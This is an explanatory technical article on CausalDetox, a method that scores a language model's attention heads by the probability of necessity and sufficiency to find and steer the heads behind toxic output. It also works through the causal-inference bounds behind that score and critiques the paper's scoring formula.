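# Finding the attention heads that produce toxic text with the probability of necessity and sufficiency

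## Attention heads, toxic text and how both are measured

Detoxifying a language model means getting it to produce less hateful, insulting or threatening text. Most methods work on the training text or the model's output. Others change the model's internal computation, and some change only a few attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information from one word to another. The right heads are hard to find. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing them with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a quantity from causal inference. PNS is the chance that an effect occurs with its supposed cause and does not occur without it.

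### How a transformer produces the next token

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

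Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that acts on every token position separately. Only the attention block carries information between positions. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, gathers information from them accordingly and writes the result to the current position. Let $r_s$ be the vector at position $s$ when it enters layer $\ell$, and let $a_{t,s}$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to position $s$ while it works on position $t$. The weights sum to one, and the head's output is

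$$z^{(\ell,h)}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, W_V^{(\ell,h)} r_s$$

where $W_V$ is a matrix, fixed in training, that determines what the head takes from each position.

Neither the attention block nor the MLP overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds to it, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name "residual stream" for the running total to this habit of adding. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer with $H$ heads does the following at position $t$:

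$$r'_t = r_t + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(\ell,h)} z^{(\ell,h)}_t \qquad\qquad r''_t = r'_t + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(r'_t)$$

The matrix $W_O$ maps a head's output to a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream's vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores are converted into probabilities.

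Wang and colleagues write $z^{(\ell,h)}$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. Their main test models have seven to eight billion parameters and typically 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 such outputs at every position.

Heads are convenient to experiment on because their outputs within a layer are added together, so a researcher can remove or shift one head's output without changing the others in that layer. The change still affects later components, so altering one head in layer 9 changes the input to the layer 9 MLP and everything after it. MLPs also write to the residual stream, and a search limited to heads cannot identify what they contribute.

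### What counts as toxic, and why change only a few heads

Much of this research follows Perspective API, a commercial classifier of online comments, in defining toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) adopted this definition in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, but warned that raters' judgements vary with their background and the context they infer, and that the definition leaves out harms such as bias that only shows over many samples.

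A language model can produce toxic text even when the prompt is not toxic. Welbl and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt from a model with 1.4 billion parameters and measured how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective API. This happened for 87% of toxic prompts and 44% of non-toxic ones. Filtering the model's output reduced these figures to 31% and 5%. The filter drew up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a second classifier accepted. Training a new model on strictly filtered data, which kept only 22% of the original documents, reduced them to 41% and 17%. However, the detoxified models were worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects.

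Wang and colleagues add other criticisms. Filters based on word lists break up sentences and miss toxicity that depends on context. Fine-tuning on human feedback needs a lot of labelling, exposes the labellers to unpleasant material and can suppress harmless language along with the harmful. Methods that edit many of a model's parameters may damage abilities unrelated to toxicity. Changing a few heads would leave nearly all of the model unchanged, and it would act before the model produces a toxic word. The argument for this approach depends on finding heads that matter for toxicity and for little else. The approach also still needs labelled data, because someone has to supply the toxic and non-toxic sentences used to find the heads.

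In CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues give every head a PNS score, a computed stand-in for the true probability, and select the $K$ highest-scoring heads. They then either steer the model, by adding a vector to the outputs of those heads while it generates text, or retrain only those heads' weights. They report less toxic output, with little loss of fluency, than when they steer heads chosen by how accurately a simple classifier can predict toxicity from each head's activations.

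### Toxicity score, perplexity and fluency score

The toxicity score, between 0 and 1, comes from Detoxify, a free classifier that Laura Hanu built at the content-moderation company Unitary. According to its model card, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the Detoxify models, was trained on comments from Wikipedia and the Civil Comments collection, each rated by up to ten annotators from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

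The score expresses how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. Welbl and colleagues note that a text scoring 0.7 on Perspective API need not be more toxic than one scoring 0.5, only more likely to be toxic. LLaMA-3-8B, one of the models in CausalDetox, has a mean toxicity score of 0.2499 on the ToxiGen sentences before any intervention. That mean could result from a quarter of its outputs being clearly toxic and the rest clean, or from every output having a small chance of being toxic.

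Classifiers of this kind also have known faults:

- **Swear words.** Unitary warns that a comment with profanity in it will probably count as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, self-mockery included.
- **Names of groups.** Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, describe classifiers that flag harmless sentences because they mention a minority and pass hostile ones that avoid slurs. On statements that human raters had checked, two existing classifiers reached an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks toxic text above harmless text) of 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Neither was Detoxify, and some of the statements came from a procedure designed to fool one of the two, so the figure is a warning and not an estimate of Detoxify's own error.
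- **Unfamiliar text.** Welbl and colleagues note that a classifier trained on forum comments is outside its territory when it scores the output of a model. If the software cuts a continuation off in mid-word, the fragment can look like an obscenity. They also found that once a model had undergone strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained.

The toxicity score's faults with swear words and group names can make a detoxification method look more effective than it is. If steering only removes profanity or stops the model from naming a group, the score falls even where the hostile claim remains.

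Two further measures check whether the text is still readable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 13 means that the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. Wang and colleagues compute perplexity with the same language model that generates the text, so the values can only be compared within one model. Mistral-7B starts at 9.37 on ToxiGen and LLaMA-3-8B at 13.01, but this difference doesn't show that Mistral-7B produces better text. Even within one model, low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

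The fluency score is meant to catch problems that perplexity misses. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, rates each output 0 if it is gibberish, 1 if it is partly understandable but awkward, and 2 if it is fluent and coherent. The scale is coarse and does not measure relevance to the prompt, so a fluent output that changes the subject can still score 2.

### The sentences and their rewrites

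CausalDetox uses three collections of sentences that contain different kinds of toxicity. It uses them both to find the heads and to test the result by having a model continue a sentence.

Hartvigsen and colleagues made ToxiGen by showing GPT-3 examples of hostile or neutral sentences about a minority and having it write more. The dataset has 274,186 statements about 13 groups. About half are toxic, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. The intended label is sometimes wrong. When people checked ordinary samples, they judged only 67.7% of the statements from toxic prompts to be toxic. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by starting from an annotated subset of 6,514 sentences.

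Implicit Hate consists mainly of tweets from American hate groups. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) define implicit hate as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor and euphemism, that disparages a protected group or person. They removed tweets with explicit keywords and had three crowd workers label each remaining tweet. All three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets, and at least two agreed on 95.3%.

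*ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) pairs rude comments with inoffensive rewrites. The researchers took comments from Reddit, Twitter and a public set of toxic comments, then paid crowd workers to remove the offence while keeping the meaning, and paid others to check the rewrites. They had picked the toxic originals with a classifier trained on the Jigsaw competition data. Detoxify was trained on the same data and, as expected, recognises these comments easily.

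| | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the sentences | GPT-3 | Mostly tweets from US hate groups | Online comments |
| Typical toxicity | Implied hostility to minorities | Coded hate | Swearing and insults |
| Author of the rewrites | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B | Crowd workers |
| Sentences in the CausalDetox evaluation | 6,566 | 7,094 | 11,915 |
| Baseline toxicity score | 0.3342 | 0.4054 | 0.8917 |
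| Valid toxic paraphrases | 88.4% | 99.57% | Does not apply |

The baseline scores for the first two collections are low, possibly because the source data include many harmless sentences. Detoxify may also fail to detect hate that contains no swear words. The averages cannot separate these two possible causes.

Only ParaDetox came with rewrites, and CausalDetox needs them. Suppose that the toxic sentences in a collection are mostly about immigration and the harmless ones mostly about cooking. A head that tracks the topic would then look like a head for toxicity. Topic is a confounder here, a shared cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. The remedy would be to have each sentence twice, identical in everything except toxicity. Wang and colleagues write this as

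$$x^{+} := x^{-}_{\text{toxicity}=\text{True}}$$

that is, the toxic sentence $x^{+}$ is what the harmless sentence $x^{-}$ would have been with toxicity switched on and everything else held fixed. Nobody can observe such a counterfactual, but a close paraphrase comes near it, because topic and most of the wording stay put.

Wang and colleagues built PARATOX to get the pairs. They gave each ToxiGen and Implicit Hate sentence to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and used separate instructions to ask for a polite, completely non-toxic paraphrase and a toxic version for use in research on offensive language. They also tried LLaMA models, but these refused too often. In their results, "ToxiGen" and "Implicit Hate" refer to these PARATOX pairs, not the original collections.

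All the non-toxic paraphrases were valid, as were 88.4% of the toxic ones for ToxiGen and 99.57% for Implicit Hate. The validity filter removed outputs that were blank, irrelevant or nonsensical, so these percentages do not measure how many of the toxic versions were in fact toxic. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure for ToxiGen to more explicit and aggressive source material, which Vicuna-13B would be more likely to refuse. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the count by Hartvigsen and colleagues, who found hardly any explicit language in ToxiGen. Whatever the reason, the sentences that dropped out are probably not a random sample.

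A machine paraphrase can change more than toxicity. The harmless version is written under an instruction to be polite, so the two halves of a pair may also differ in formality and length, and a head that responds to formal language would again be mistaken for a toxicity head. Human rewrites have this problem too. In ParaDetox, they shortened the average sentence from 12.1 to 10.4 words.

Preserving meaning is the harder problem. Logacheva and colleagues let their workers decline to rewrite a sentence when its content was offensive in itself, because no rewording could remove the offence and keep the meaning. ToxiGen and Implicit Hate contain many such sentences, yet Vicuna-13B returned a valid harmless version every time. In many of those cases it must have either changed the claim or restated it politely, and the politely restated "non-toxic" sentences are still hateful.

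Some evidence supports machine rewrites. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) replaced the ParaDetox crowd workers with GPT-4o-mini and found that it did about as well. But they used a different model from the one behind PARATOX, and they only tested rewriting toxic text as harmless text. In PARATOX the toxic half of each pair is machine-written too, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the biases of Vicuna-13B could carry over into both the evaluation and the steering vectors.

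## Necessity, sufficiency and the probability of both

A head may respond differently to the toxic and harmless sentences in a pair without influencing what the model writes. To call the head a cause, a researcher needs to know whether changing its behavior would have changed the text. Causal inference defines three probabilities for this, and their values can differ widely for the same head.

Suppose for now that a head is either on or off and that an output is either toxic or not. Each time the model writes a continuation is one run. A run includes the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens, so the same prompt can lead to a toxic output in one run and a harmless one in the next.

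The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of toxic outputs produced with the head on that would have been non-toxic with it off. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of non-toxic outputs produced with the head off that would have been toxic with it on. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all runs in which the output would be toxic with the head on and non-toxic with it off.

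In symbols, let $X$ be 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off, and let $Y$ be 1 if the output is toxic and 0 if it is not. Write $Y_{\text{on}}$ for the value that $Y$ would take in a given run with the head on, and $Y_{\text{off}}$ for its value in the same run with the head off. Then

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{\text{off}}=0 \mid X=1,\, Y=1)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P(Y_{\text{on}}=1 \mid X=0,\, Y=0)$$

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(Y_{\text{on}}=1,\; Y_{\text{off}}=0)$$

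The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, traces the idea of a necessary cause to David Hume in 1748 and the distinction between necessary and sufficient causes to John Stuart Mill in 1843. Courts apply a version of PN when they award damages only if the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's act. Pearl (1999) gave all three quantities their present form in *Probabilities of causation*. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a follow-up with the same main title, worked out how much a researcher can learn about them from data.

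### Why experiments give only a range for PNS

PNS depends on what the model would write in the same run with the head on and with it off, but each run shows only one of these outcomes. Rerunning the prompt with the head off normally draws new random numbers, so a harmless second output may be due to chance rather than the head. Many runs in each condition show how often the output is toxic with the head on and how often with it off, but not how often the same run would be toxic with the head on and harmless with it off.

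Pearl illustrates the problem with a bet on a fair coin. A gambler who bets on heads wins half the time, and so does one who bets on tails. If a correct guess wins, betting on heads has a PNS of 1/2, because in half of all tosses a bet on heads would win and a bet on tails would lose. If the bookmaker instead ignores the bet and pays out according to the coin alone, the winning rates are the same but the PNS is zero. Even a perfect experiment that recorded only bets and winnings could not distinguish the two games.

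The frequencies do set limits, however. If "toxic if on" means that the researcher has set the head to on, then

$$\max\big(0,\; P(\text{toxic if on}) - P(\text{toxic if off})\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{PNS} \;\le\; \min\big(P(\text{toxic if on}),\; P(\text{non-toxic if off})\big)$$

To see where these limits come from, take a head for which 30% of outputs are toxic when it is on and 20% when it is off. Every run belongs to one of four groups, according to what would happen in each condition. The experiment doesn't reveal the size of the groups, and very different sizes can produce the same two frequencies:

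| Group of runs | Sizes that give the lowest PNS | Sizes that give the highest PNS |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic whether the head is on or off | 20% | 0% |
| Toxic only with the head on (this is PNS) | 10% | 30% |
| Toxic only with the head off | 0% | 20% |
| Non-toxic whether the head is on or off | 70% | 50% |
| **Toxic if on, in total** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **Toxic if off, in total** | **20%** | **20%** |

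If 30% of outputs are toxic with the head on and 20% are toxic with it off, at least 10% of runs must be toxic only with the head on. The share can't exceed 30%, because only 30% are toxic with the head on. PNS therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The share of outputs that are non-toxic with the head off is also an upper limit, but at 80% it is too high to narrow this range.

Tian and Pearl derived the bounds with linear programming, which finds the smallest and largest PNS among all the group sizes that fit the data. They showed that nobody can narrow the range without more data or more assumptions. Later researchers have added assumptions, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds with partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another.

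### When the lower bound is exact

If turning the head on never makes a toxic output non-toxic, the group "toxic only with the head off" is empty and PNS equals its lower bound, which is 0.10 in the example. Pearl calls this condition monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for an attention head because later layers can use the information the head passes on in more than one way. If a head passes on the name of a minority, the model might insult that group after one prompt and object to an insult after another. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) calculates PN and PS exactly by assuming either monotonicity or conditional independence, but warns that both assumptions may fail in practice.

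In 1989, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland studied a condition weaker than monotonicity, which here would mean that the head makes toxic output more likely on every prompt. According to Pearl, this condition does not narrow the bounds. He also offers a partial test of monotonicity. If it holds, the model's ordinary toxicity rate must lie between the rates with the head always off and always on. A head that fails this test is not monotonic, but one that passes may not be monotonic either.

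Unlike medical researchers, those studying a language model can get around this problem by having the model always choose the most probable token, which removes the random draw. Each prompt then has one output with the head on and one with it off, so they can find the PNS for a set of prompts by counting those whose output is toxic only with the head on. The result would apply only to text that the model generates this way.

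For randomly sampled text, the result depends on how the software turns a random number into a token, even if both conditions reuse the same random numbers. Suppose the model must produce one of three words, of which A and C are toxic and B is harmless. With the head on, the probabilities are 30% for A and 70% for B. With the head off, they are 80% for B and 20% for C. The software divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal these probabilities and picks the word whose segment contains the random number.

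- If the software lists the words in the order A, C, B, numbers below 0.3 give a toxic word with the head on and numbers below 0.2 give one with it off. Only the numbers between 0.2 and 0.3 make the head decisive, so PNS is 0.10.
- If the order is A, B, C, numbers below 0.3 still give a toxic word with the head on, but with the head off only numbers above 0.8 do. The head is decisive for every number below 0.3, so PNS is 0.30.

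The model and its probabilities are identical in both cases, but PNS is at the bottom of its range in one and at the top in the other. Pearl proved more generally that the probabilities of causation have no unique value if the circumstances determine only the probability of an outcome and not the outcome itself. Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to calculate PNS exactly because this requires counterfactual outcomes, so they estimate a lower bound from labelled sentences.

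### Watching a head is weaker than switching it

The bounds above need an experiment in which someone switches the head on or off. If a researcher only records when the head is active, an insulting prompt could be a confounder, because it might both activate the head and provoke a toxic reply. Tian and Pearl show that, without further assumptions, the lower bound on PNS from such records is always zero. To get a higher bound, the researcher has to run an experiment or argue that the analysis accounts for every shared cause.

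Records can still be useful alongside an experiment. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 in 1,000 patients die when researchers assign them a drug, and 14 in 1,000 die when researchers withhold it. Among patients who decide for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Together, the two sets of figures imply a PN of exactly 1, so every user who died would have survived without the drug, even though the experiment alone suggests that the drug is almost harmless. PNS is only between 0.002 and 0.016, because the drug makes no difference to most patients.

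A head can therefore have a low PNS even when its PN is 1. If a model is rarely toxic, a head that is necessary for every toxic output will still have a small PNS. This isn't a problem when comparing heads on the same prompts, but it makes PNS values from different datasets hard to compare.

### How PNS combines PN and PS

Pearl proved that the three probabilities are related by

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(\text{on, toxic})\cdot \mathrm{PN} \;+\; P(\text{off, non-toxic})\cdot \mathrm{PS}$$

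If the head is decisive in a run, the run is toxic when the head is on and non-toxic when it is off. PN is the share of decisive runs among those where the head is on and the text is toxic, and PS is the share among those where the head is off and the text is non-toxic. The formula adds up the decisive runs from both groups.

In the earlier example, the output is toxic in 30% of runs with the head on and 20% with it off, so PNS is 0.10 if monotonicity holds. If researchers turn the head on in a random half of the runs, the head is on and the output toxic in 15% of all runs, and the head is off and the output non-toxic in 40%. Because the runs are chosen at random, PN is PNS divided by the toxicity rate with the head on, which is 0.10/0.30, or one third. The other two thirds of the toxic outputs with the head on would have been toxic even with it off. Similarly, PS is PNS divided by the non-toxicity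 rate with the head off, which is 0.10/0.80, or one eighth. The weighted sum of PN and PS is $0.15 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.40 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.10$, which equals PNS. Without monotonicity, PN could be anywhere from one third to 1, and PS anywhere from one eighth to three eighths.

When heads work together, one can have a high PN but a low PS. Suppose that an output is toxic only if heads A and B are both on, and that B is on in 10% of runs whatever A does. Turning A off would have prevented every toxic output, so A has a PN of 1. Turning A on in a harmless run produces toxicity only if B is on, so A has a PS of 0.1.

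In Pearl's classic example, a struck match and oxygen are equally necessary for a fire. Oxygen is almost always present, so striking a match is very likely to be sufficient. Adding oxygen rarely starts a fire, because somebody would also have to strike a match. Similarly, a head is more likely to be sufficient if the other heads it needs are often active.

Now suppose that either head alone is enough to produce toxic text. Half of the prompts turn both heads on, and the other half leave both off. In a toxic run, turning A off changes nothing because B still produces toxic text, so A has a PN of 0. In a harmless run, turning A on would produce toxic text, so its PS is 1. Pearl describes a firing squad with two accurate riflemen who both shoot on the captain's order. Either shot would have been sufficient to kill the prisoner, so neither was necessary.

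| | PN of head A | PS of head A | PNS of head A | Effect of turning A off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads needed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Prevents all toxic output |
| Either head enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Prevents none |

Removing the head with the higher PNS would achieve nothing. Its PNS of 0.5 comes entirely from harmless runs that it could have made toxic. Wang and colleagues interpret a high PNS as a sign that the effect occurs if and only if the feature does. This is right for values close to 1, but a moderate value can reflect sufficiency alone. Selecting several heads would help in this example, because A and B have the same PNS and a method that picked both could switch them off together.

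### Spurious and redundant features

PNS entered machine learning as a way to judge what a neural network has learned. CausalDetox relies on *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022), whose first author is Yixin Wang, not the Yian Wang of CausalDetox. Representation learning means reducing complicated data, such as the pixels of an image, to a few informative features. Networks often learn features that are only incidentally correlated with the label. If the dogs in a photo collection usually stand on grass, a network can use the grass to recognise dogs, and it will do badly on photos taken elsewhere.

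Requiring sufficiency rules out spurious features, such as grass in pictures of dogs. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes people label it "dog", but adding grass doesn't, so grass has a low probability of sufficiency (PS) however well it predicts the label. In a language model, a head that only tracks the topic of a sentence would be like the grass.

Requiring necessity rules out redundant features. Wang and Jordan consider a feature that is on when an image shows both a dog's face and four legs. Removing one leg turns this feature off, but people would still label the picture "dog". The combined feature therefore has a low PN, whereas the face alone has a high one. Because PNS accounts for both PN and PS, Wang and Jordan use it to look for features that are neither spurious nor redundant.

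Scoring each feature separately gives weaker protection against redundancy. Wang and Jordan give the example of a feature that is a noisy copy of another. The pair has a high PNS, even though the copy adds nothing once the original is known. They therefore define a conditional PNS, which measures the effect of changing one feature while holding the others fixed. CausalDetox scores heads separately and has no step for removing a head that does the same job as a higher-ranked one.

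Wang and Jordan also had to extend PNS beyond binary causes, which matters for attention heads because a head's output is a vector with no natural "off" value. They compare a feature's actual value with the other values it could take, weighted by how often those values occur in the data. For a head, "off" then means some other typical output rather than no output at all.

As a result, PN depends on the data. Wang and Jordan (2024) point out in the journal version that if most of the images without a dog's face show dogs looking away from the camera, people will still label them "dog", and the face will not count as necessary. It would count as necessary if those images contained no dogs. For the same reason, a head that is necessary for the coded hostility in ToxiGen may not be necessary for the swearing in ParaDetox.

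Wang and Jordan extend the lower bound to features of this kind and use it for their estimates. They prefer it to the upper bound because a high lower bound guarantees a high PNS, while a high upper bound does not. But ranking heads by their lower bounds can put them in the wrong order. Suppose toxicity is 30% with either of two heads on, and falls to 20% with head A off and 28% with head B off. The lower bounds are 0.10 for A and 0.02 for B, yet B's true PNS could be as high as 0.30 and A's as low as 0.10.

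Moving from images to attention heads also changes the cause and the effect. In Wang and Jordan's setting, annotators look at a picture and then label it, so the pixels cause the label. In CausalDetox, the labels belong to sentences that the model reads, and each sentence has its label before any head processes it, so changing a head's output cannot change the label. It can only change what the model writes next, and a head that recognises toxic text does not necessarily help to produce it.

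## How each head is scored

Wang and colleagues calculate the PNS score from labelled sentences, without switching any head on or off. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model reads toxic and non-toxic sentences while the software records the output of every head.
2. A neural network compresses these outputs into 32 numbers per sentence, which stand in for confounders such as topic and style.
3. For each head, a linear regression predicts the sentence's label from the head's output and the 32 numbers.
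4. A formula, equation (5) in CausalDetox, converts the regression's coefficients into the head's PNS score.
5. The software ranks the heads by score and selects the top $K$.

Wang and colleagues take the formula from Wang and Jordan and refer readers to them for the derivation. The derivation shows that the score mainly measures how well a head's output predicts the label. Researchers can use the score to rank heads, but it does not equal the logarithm of PNS, so equation (5) is incorrect.

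### Recording the heads and inferring the confounder

In LLaMA-3-8B, a head outputs a vector of 128 numbers at each token position. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they use the vector from the last position or an average across positions. They split the sentence pairs in half, compute the scores and steering vectors on one half, and test them on the other. They then swap the halves and average the results.

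The outputs of different heads vary together because all the heads process the same sentence. Nobody has labelled the sentences by topic or style, so Wang and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to estimate these shared influences from the heads' outputs.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from that list. The list is too short to hold everything, so the encoder learns to keep the patterns that help most with rebuilding, such as those that affect hundreds of heads at once.

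In the variational version, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number instead of a single value, and the decoder works from a random draw. If $x$ is the input and $c$ is the compressed list, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(c\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid c)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the input accurately. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from a simple default distribution $p(c)$. Subtracting it makes the encoder less likely to memorise individual inputs.

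After training, Wang and colleagues use the encoder's mean for sentence $i$ as that sentence's confounder $c_i$, which has 32 dimensions in every experiment. Wang and Jordan choose the number of dimensions by trial and use 64 for images. Adding dimensions improves the fit to the data, but the data then determine $c_i$ less precisely.

Wang and colleagues report that $c_i$ is stable when they encode held-out sentences repeatedly. If they reused one trained encoder, $c_i$ had to be stable, because the encoder always gives the same mean for the same input. A stable $c_i$ could also fail to capture the topic.

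### The regression and the formula

Let $z_i$ be the head's output for sentence $i$, and let the label $y_i$ be 1 if the sentence is toxic and 0 if it is not. The regression is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta^\top z_i + \gamma^\top c_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the coefficients and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error with variance $\sigma^2$. This model treats the label as an ordinary number, so it can predict impossible values such as 1.2. Wang and Jordan also describe a version for categories that avoids this.

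The formula needs two quantities for each sentence:

$$a_i = \beta^\top (z_i - \bar z) \qquad\qquad b_i = \gamma^\top (c_i - \bar c)$$

Here $\bar z$ and $\bar c$ are averages over all sentences. The head's contribution $a_i$ is the amount by which its output moves the predicted label above or below the average, and $b_i$ is the confounder's contribution. In this notation, equation (5) is

$$\text{PNS score} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^2 + 2a_ib_i\big) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i+b_i)^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i^2\right)$$

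The two forms are equal because $(a+b)^2 - b^2 = a^2 + 2ab$. The second form measures how much more the full predictions vary than the confounder's part alone. A head scores high if its contribution adds a lot of variation to the predictions, relative to the size of the errors.

Take four sentences and an error variance of 0.1:

| Sentence | $a$ | $b$ | $a^2+2ab$ | $(a+b)^2$ | $b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
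| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **0** | **0.42** | **0.46** | **0.04** |

Dividing 0.42 by $2\sigma^2 = 0.2$ gives a score of 2.1. This score can't be the natural logarithm of a probability, because the probability would have to be about 8.2, and a probability can't be greater than 1.

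Adding data can also raise the score when it shouldn't. If each of the four sentences appeared twice, the score would double to 4.2. But Wang and Jordan define the PNS of a dataset as the product of the PNS values of its data points, so adding sentences can never raise it.

It is easiest to see what the score measures when the confounder contributes nothing, so that every $b_i$ is zero. If $\sigma^2$ is the regression's mean squared error, the formula then becomes

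$$\text{PNS score} = \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the regression explains. The score rises with $R^2$, so ranking the heads by PNS score would be the same as ranking them by $R^2$. The main baseline in CausalDetox ranks heads by the accuracy of a simple classifier, called a linear probe. The two rankings can differ, because $R^2$ depends on how far off each prediction is and accuracy only on whether it is right. But both measure prediction, so any causal element in the PNS score has to come from the confounder.

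The confounder affects the score in two ways. Including it in the regression changes $\beta$. If $c$ already captures the topic, a head that only tracks the topic should get small coefficients. However, the formula contains the term $2ab$, which raises the score of a head whose contribution rises and falls with the confounder's.

Suppose a second head's contributions to the four predictions equal the values of $b$ in the table. Its score is then $0.12/0.2 = 0.6$. If its contributions were the same size but unrelated to the confounder's, the score would be 0.2, and if they had the opposite signs, it would be −0.2. The formula can therefore triple a head's score because the head varies with the confounder, which is the opposite of what an adjustment for confounding should do.

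Wang and Jordan limit this problem in their algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, by penalising features that the confounder can predict. The $2ab$ terms then sum to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues describe no such penalty when scoring heads.

### Whether the formula follows from Theorem 7

The lower bound on PNS normally requires an experiment that switches the head on and off. Theorem 7 in the 2022 preprint by Wang and Jordan gives conditions under which labelled data are enough. (It is Theorem 5 in the version that Wang and Jordan published in 2024.) For a feature $Z$ and $n$ data points, the bound is

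$$\mathrm{PNS}_n \;\ge\; \prod_{i=1}^{n}\int \big[P(Y=y_i\mid Z=z_i, C) - P(Y=y_i\mid Z\neq z_i, C)\big]\,P(C)\,dC$$

For a head, the expression in square brackets is the probability that sentence $i$ has its actual label given the head's actual output, minus the probability that it has that label given the head's other possible outputs, with the confounder $C$ held fixed. The integral averages this difference over the values of $C$, and the product multiplies the averages for all the sentences. The result is only guaranteed to be a lower bound if none of the averages is negative, since two negative numbers have a positive product.

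The theorem assumes that the data cause the label, that nothing else influences both, and that the parts of the data vary together only because of the common cause $C$. It also has three technical conditions:

- Pinpointability means that the data determine the value of $C$. If two different values of $C$ could have produced the same data, nobody can hold $C$ fixed.
- Positivity means that fixing $C$ doesn't rule out any values that the feature's inputs can otherwise take. If it did, the data would contain no examples of what happens in those cases.
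- Observability means that the inputs used by the feature can occur in every combination. Two pixels that always have the same brightness would violate this condition, because the data could not separate their effects.

To get from the theorem to a formula, Wang and Jordan take five further steps in an appendix:

1. They replace the probability of each label with the height of a normal curve centred on the regression's prediction.
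2. They replace "other possible outputs" with the average output.
3. They approximate $e^x$ by $1+x$, which is accurate for small $x$. Each sentence's factor in the product becomes $q_i/\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$, where $q_i = (a_i^2 + 2a_ib_i + 2a_i\varepsilon_i)/2\sigma^2$.
4. They use the same approximation in reverse to replace $q_i$ with $e^{q_i-1}$, so that the product becomes the exponential of a sum.
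5. They drop the terms that contain the errors $\varepsilon_i$, because these cancel out over the dataset.

The result is

$$\log(\text{lower bound}) \;\approx\; \text{PNS score} \;-\; n \;-\; \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

Wang and Jordan use an approximation sign and call the last two terms a constant. Wang and colleagues write an equals sign, omit the constant, and have log PNS on the left instead of the logarithm of its lower bound. Equation (5) therefore follows from Theorem 7 only approximately and up to a constant.

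In the example with four sentences, the missing constant is −3.07. Adding it to 2.1 gives −0.97, the logarithm of 0.38. That number could be a probability, but it is not a reliable bound. If we ignore the errors, $q$ is 0 for the second sentence, so the product over all four sentences should also be 0. Step 4 replaces that sentence's 0 with $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The approximation is only good when $q$ is close to 1, and a head that hardly affects the prediction has values of $q$ close to 0.

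Step 1 causes another problem, because the height of a normal curve is a probability density and can be greater than 1. With an error variance of 0.1, the curve peaks at 1.26. The calculation might therefore not give a valid probability, even without the later approximations.

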